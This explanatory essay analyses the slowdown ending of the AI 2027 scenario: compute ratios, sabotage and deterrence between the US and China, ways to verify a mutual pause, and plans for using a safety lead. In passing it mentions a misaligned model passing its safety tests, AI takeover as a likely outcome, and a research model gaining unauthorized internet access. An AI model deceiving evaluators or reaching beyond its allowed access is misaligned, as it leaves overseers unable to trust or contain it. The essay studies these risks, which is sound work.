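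By January 2028 the penalty is much smaller. Safer-2, whose reasoning people can still read, has a multiplier of about 70, and DeepCent's would be about 95 if it grew steadily from August to February. If these multipliers leave out the effect of compute, OpenBrain would do research about 1.6 times as fast as DeepCent (√5 × 70/95), so it could have kept the readable model for some time before replacing it with Safer-3. How long would depend on how much further readable models could improve.

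### The refusal in April 2028

In AI 2027, some of OpenBrain's alignment researchers beg in April for more time to check Safer-4, but they don't get it because DeepCent is "hot on their tails". Going by the scenario's own numbers, OpenBrain could probably have given them at least a month.

This estimate favors DeepCent by assuming that the two companies were level in February. OpenBrain then takes two months to reach Safer-4. With a fifth of the compute and α = 0.5, DeepCent needs 2.2 times as long for the same progress, so it arrives about two and a half months after OpenBrain. If sabotage continues to slow DeepCent by 40%, the gap grows to five and a half months. With a low α of 0.3 and no sabotage, the gap would still be more than a month.

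The dates in the story suggest the lower end of this range. By June DeepCent-2 is superhuman at everything and has had time to win its government's trust, so DeepCent probably built it in May. Even a month would be useful, since OpenBrain developed Safer-2 in about that time. At the end of the month OpenBrain would still have had five times DeepCent's compute, and could have continued at less than half speed.

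The refusal makes more sense given the strategy the President picks in February, which Safer-3 labels "We win, they lose". Under it, America gains enough advantage to crush China militarily or destroy it from within. Keeping level with DeepCent would fail by that standard. Safer-3 also offers a compromise with China that would give both countries more time. According to a footnote by the AI Futures Project, Safer-3 still sees some risk of losing control of its successors through unknown problems, and thinks it could reduce that risk with more freedom to be cautious. So the model that designed Safer-4 shares some of the worries of the researchers who asked for more time.

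The refusal has better reasons behind it than the gap in research. OpenBrain cannot see exactly how far DeepCent has got, and an error of a few weeks could matter a lot when both are close to superintelligence. Safer-3 also warned that a country that kept its AIs confined would lose to one that put them to work in its army and factories. But OpenBrain could have left Safer-3 running the factories while people examined Safer-4.

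More time might also have achieved little. AIs wrote most of the safety case for Safer-4, and by then they were explaining their work to OpenBrain's staff "at a maddeningly slow rate". If nobody could follow the explanation, a second month of it might not have helped. That would be a reason to stop earlier, at Safer-2 or Safer-3, when checking was easier and OpenBrain's compute advantage was just as large.

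### What could end the advantage

If DeepCent stole Safer-3, OpenBrain would lose its lead but keep its compute ratio. Both companies would have the same model, and OpenBrain could still keep pace with DeepCent at 45% of full speed. The only option it would lose is stopping completely. In the story, both projects have security designed to resist states by December 2027, so another theft is unlikely, though some Chinese officials had suggested in August that agents could physically break into a datacenter.

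An attack on Taiwan would reduce OpenBrain's lead more slowly, because it would not remove the chips OpenBrain already has. In the story, over 80% of American AI chips come from Taiwan's TSMC, and some Chinese officials want to act against the island as early as August. If OpenBrain's compute stopped growing and DeepCent's grew 1.7-fold a year, as China's seems to have done in 2026, the ratio of OpenBrain's compute to DeepCent's would fall from 5 to 2.9 after one year, 1.7 after two and 1 after three. The required pace at α = 0.5 would rise from 45% to 58%, 76% and 100%. DeepCent's growth would probably be slower than this, since many of China's smuggled chips also come from TSMC. A slowdown of a few months could continue despite the loss of Taiwan, but one of several years probably could not.

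Domestic politics could shorten or lengthen the slowdown. By March 2028, most of the American public wants AI to stop. The Vice President campaigns on having kept OpenBrain from creating dangerous superintelligence, and OpenBrain creates Safer-4 a month later. If voters had known that some researchers wanted more time, they would presumably have supported them.

The pressure to speed up would come from people closer to the project. The trailing companies gave up their chips so that OpenBrain could protect America's lead. If OpenBrain then ran at half speed for a year, those companies' leaders, who sit on the Oversight Committee, could fairly ask for the chips back. The vote to slow down passed by only 6–4, and a long slowdown would give the committee many chances to reverse it.

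### Sabotage and deterrence

China might also attack the pooled project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a government would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival become dominant. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It resembles nuclear mutual assured destruction, except that each country threatens the other's AI project instead of its population. If both countries expect any bid for dominance to be sabotaged, neither should make one.

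Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the attacks to expect under this theory, from hacking datacenters to physical strikes on them and their power supply. In a footnote on China's threat of war, the AI Futures Project cites the paper as an argument that the logic of nuclear deterrence also applies to some extent to AGI.

Pooling looks very much like a bid for dominance, because it more than doubles OpenBrain's compute within weeks and the government arranges it. According to the theory, China should threaten to attack in November or December 2027, before OpenBrain has secured the new sites. A strike that destroyed 60% of OpenBrain's compute would bring the ratio back to 2, canceling the gain from the merger. In the story, China considers war but mostly tries hacking and diplomacy.

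A common objection to MAIM is that it requires a government to know when its rival is close to superintelligence. In AI 2027, the world learns about Agent-4 from a newspaper after the model has been at work for weeks, and by then China has lost its last spy at OpenBrain. A government that finds out so late may have no time to make a threat, let alone carry it out.

Sabotage may also do too little. In AI 2027, American attacks slow DeepCent by 40%, but it still builds a superhuman model a few months later. Physical strikes would do more damage, but copies of the weights could survive elsewhere, and the attacker would risk a much larger war. DeepCent's main site is at Tianwan, the world's largest nuclear power plant in the story, so a threat to bomb it might be too dangerous to be believable.

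DeepCent is also more exposed to attack than OpenBrain. By December it works entirely from this one zone, while OpenBrain's pooled compute is spread over many sites that used to belong to different companies. China would have to hit many of those sites to restore the compute ratio from before the pooling, so its threats will do less to restrain OpenBrain.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics of deterrence. They expect capable countries to threaten sabotage in any case, because no superpower would stay passive while a rival's lead became insurmountable. They want stabilizing measures to make such a standoff safer. Their view is plausible, and it would give OpenBrain a reason to use its sustainable pace, since a company that only keeps level with its rivals is less threatening than one that is pulling away.

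But China would have to trust that OpenBrain was holding back. With α = 0.5, OpenBrain could return to 2.2 times DeepCent's speed at any time. China's leaders in the story fear this kind of reserve in December, when the two companies' models are still about equal. Without a way to check OpenBrain's pace, a voluntary slowdown might do little to calm them.

### A slowdown on both sides

If DeepCent slows down too, OpenBrain needs a much smaller margin, or none. America has several chances to arrange this in AI 2027. Chinese diplomats propose arms control in August 2027 but make no progress. In December the two governments discuss a pause, a shared project and an international regulator, but neither wants to look weak or trusts the inspections. In February the President rejects the compromise Safer-3 suggests.

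A larger lead does not seem to make the American side more eager to negotiate. In the race ending, China is three months behind in November and offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty. OpenBrain's leaders respond, "Why stop when we are winning?" Anthropic argues that a large American lead would make China more willing to negotiate. That may be right, but the US would also have to be willing to make a deal.

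The technical part looks easier than the politics. The AI Futures Project lists four ways for each country to check on the other.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | Spies, satellites and hackers look for large training runs | A well-guarded secret site could escape them |
| Turning chips off | Inspectors confirm that the chips are not running | Both countries lose the use of an enormous amount of compute |
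| Monitoring devices | Each registered chip sits in a secure box with a device that reports what it is doing | Both sides must help design the devices and let inspectors in |
| AI lie detectors | Officials answer questions about cheating | The technology is unproven, and politicians dislike it |

No method would find every chip, so each government has to consider how much the other could do in secret. Suppose DeepCent hid 5% of its compute, or 0.5% of the world total, and stopped using the rest. OpenBrain would then have 100 times as much compute. By the formula for the sustainable pace, it could keep level with DeepCent at 10% of full speed if α = 0.5, or 1% if α = 1. Without a deal, it could slow only to 45% or 20%, respectively.

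China would be taking a bigger risk. If OpenBrain hid 5% of its compute after pooling, it would have 2.5% of the world total, a quarter of what DeepCent has. With α = 0.5, DeepCent would have to keep going at half speed to be safe against such cheating. Before pooling, the hidden 5% would have been only 1% of the world total, and DeepCent could have slowed to 32% of full speed. Pooling therefore makes a deep mutual slowdown harder for China to accept, although a single American project might be simpler to inspect than six.

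This is also a reason to prefer monitored research to a complete pause. A small secret datacenter can slowly get ahead if every known one is idle, but it has little chance of catching up if the large ones keep working on safer models under supervision.

The American government in AI 2027 builds part of such a system by itself. In December it requires all chips to carry tamper-resistant hardware, including location tracking. It reaches an agreement with China only in July, when the two countries agree to replace their chips in step so that neither gains by backing out.

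Real diplomacy in late 2026 is at an earlier stage. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree in 2027 that humans must always keep control of AI. The proposed Manchester Compact would call for human ability to intervene, incident reporting by companies and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). These measures could help governments recognize a case like Agent-4 sooner. But they would not limit compute or the speed of research, so they would not reduce the lead a careful company needs.

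Britain also can't secure the participation of the US and China, the two countries that matter most. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs both. The case for the effort is strong, at least on technical grounds. Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports.

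The AI Futures Project's recommendation, Plan A, goes much further. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes it as an arms control deal in which the US and China regulate frontier AI jointly, so that each can take its time without worrying that the other is cutting corners. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents it as a wish list rather than a forecast like AI 2027.

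Chip controls may not be enough for such a deal, however. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out Plan A, one commenter argues that researchers will probably find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wants to restrict who may share AI research. Another replies that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. Pooled chips would also protect OpenBrain much less if DeepCent could reach superintelligence with only a few of its own.

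### How much time is enough

Real pauses have so far lasted days or weeks. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Even if both pauses had stopped all of its research, they would have used up 25 days, between a tenth and a fifth of a lead of four to eight months.

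OpenAI needed no help from the government or its competitors to pause training in September. But that pause dealt with a containment problem, and the company could resume training behind stronger barriers. In AI 2027, OpenBrain had to replace its best model and change how it trained the next one, which took about three months. The 2026 cases show that a leading company will stop briefly after an alarming incident, but they are weak evidence that one would stop for three months while a competitor caught up.

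The AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen have worked out how a responsible company could best spend a lead of one to 12 months, a situation they call Plan C. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* explains that the company should usually continue AI development until its AIs can automate both AI research and safety research, then pause. More capable AIs speed up safety work, so a month's pause is more useful later than earlier. The company should use most of its lead to make these AIs trustworthy, then deliberately put them in charge of the work. It should save some of the lead so that the AIs can also proceed carefully.

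OpenBrain does some of this by accident. It stops in October, when Agent-4 is already better at AI research than any human, but it has to go back to weaker models because it can't trust Agent-4. It also uses up its whole lead and relies on pooling compute to build a new one. By April people can no longer keep up with the research, and the AIs are in charge, though no one clearly decided they should be. Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to drift into this position and think it is a bad strategy.

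They are not confident that a good strategy would be enough either, and they think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows Plan C. OpenBrain is somewhat better off than such a company because its government helps with both compute and sabotage of China, and Plan C does not include sabotage. But they list government help as a way to buy time, not as a solution.

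The roadmap's "China match" idea also fits the compute ratio well. Under this policy, American companies go only as fast as China would go by default. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest it for a world where China advances mainly by stealing American work, because an early slowdown then has almost no downside. OpenBrain's sustainable pace is a version of the same policy, but it relies on an advantage in chips instead of China's dependence on American work.

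The other, which they call "self immolation", is to stop and let a competitor overtake. The company would put all its resources into safety and give the results to whoever is ahead. This would remove the need for a margin, but they doubt that chief executives would accept it, and the competitor might not use the results. AI 2027 illustrates the second problem. In June 2028, American diplomats warn that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer tests designed by Safer-4. China has its older models build and run the tests. DeepCent-2 passes, and China does not change course.

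Plan A would spread AI development over about a decade. Larsen told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a deal that bans runaway intelligence explosions but still lets the economy roughly double every year. OpenBrain could not gain a decade by pooling compute. Even with α = 1 and constant sabotage, the ratio would stretch a one-year takeoff to about eight years. With α = 0.5 and no sabotage, the takeoff would last little more than two years.

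Some people want the slower path to last even longer. An *AI 2040* author said in the online discussion that Plan S, a shutdown of AI development, might be better than Plan A. Another participant thought that tight limits on compute supply could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, even if algorithm research continued.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, would reject using a margin to build it first. MIRI thinks even the winner would lose control of a superintelligence, because nobody knows how to align one. It favors a worldwide halt until researchers can show that it is safe to continue, which could take decades. Under its proposal, the US and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, tracks chips and restricts dangerous research.

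The disagreement is largely about how quickly extra time improves the odds. The extra time from pooling is very valuable if a few months of careful work can solve most of the problem, but stretching a one-year takeoff to two years hardly matters if the work takes decades. AI 2027's slowdown ending depends on the optimistic answer, since OpenBrain has an aligned model within about three months of the vote.
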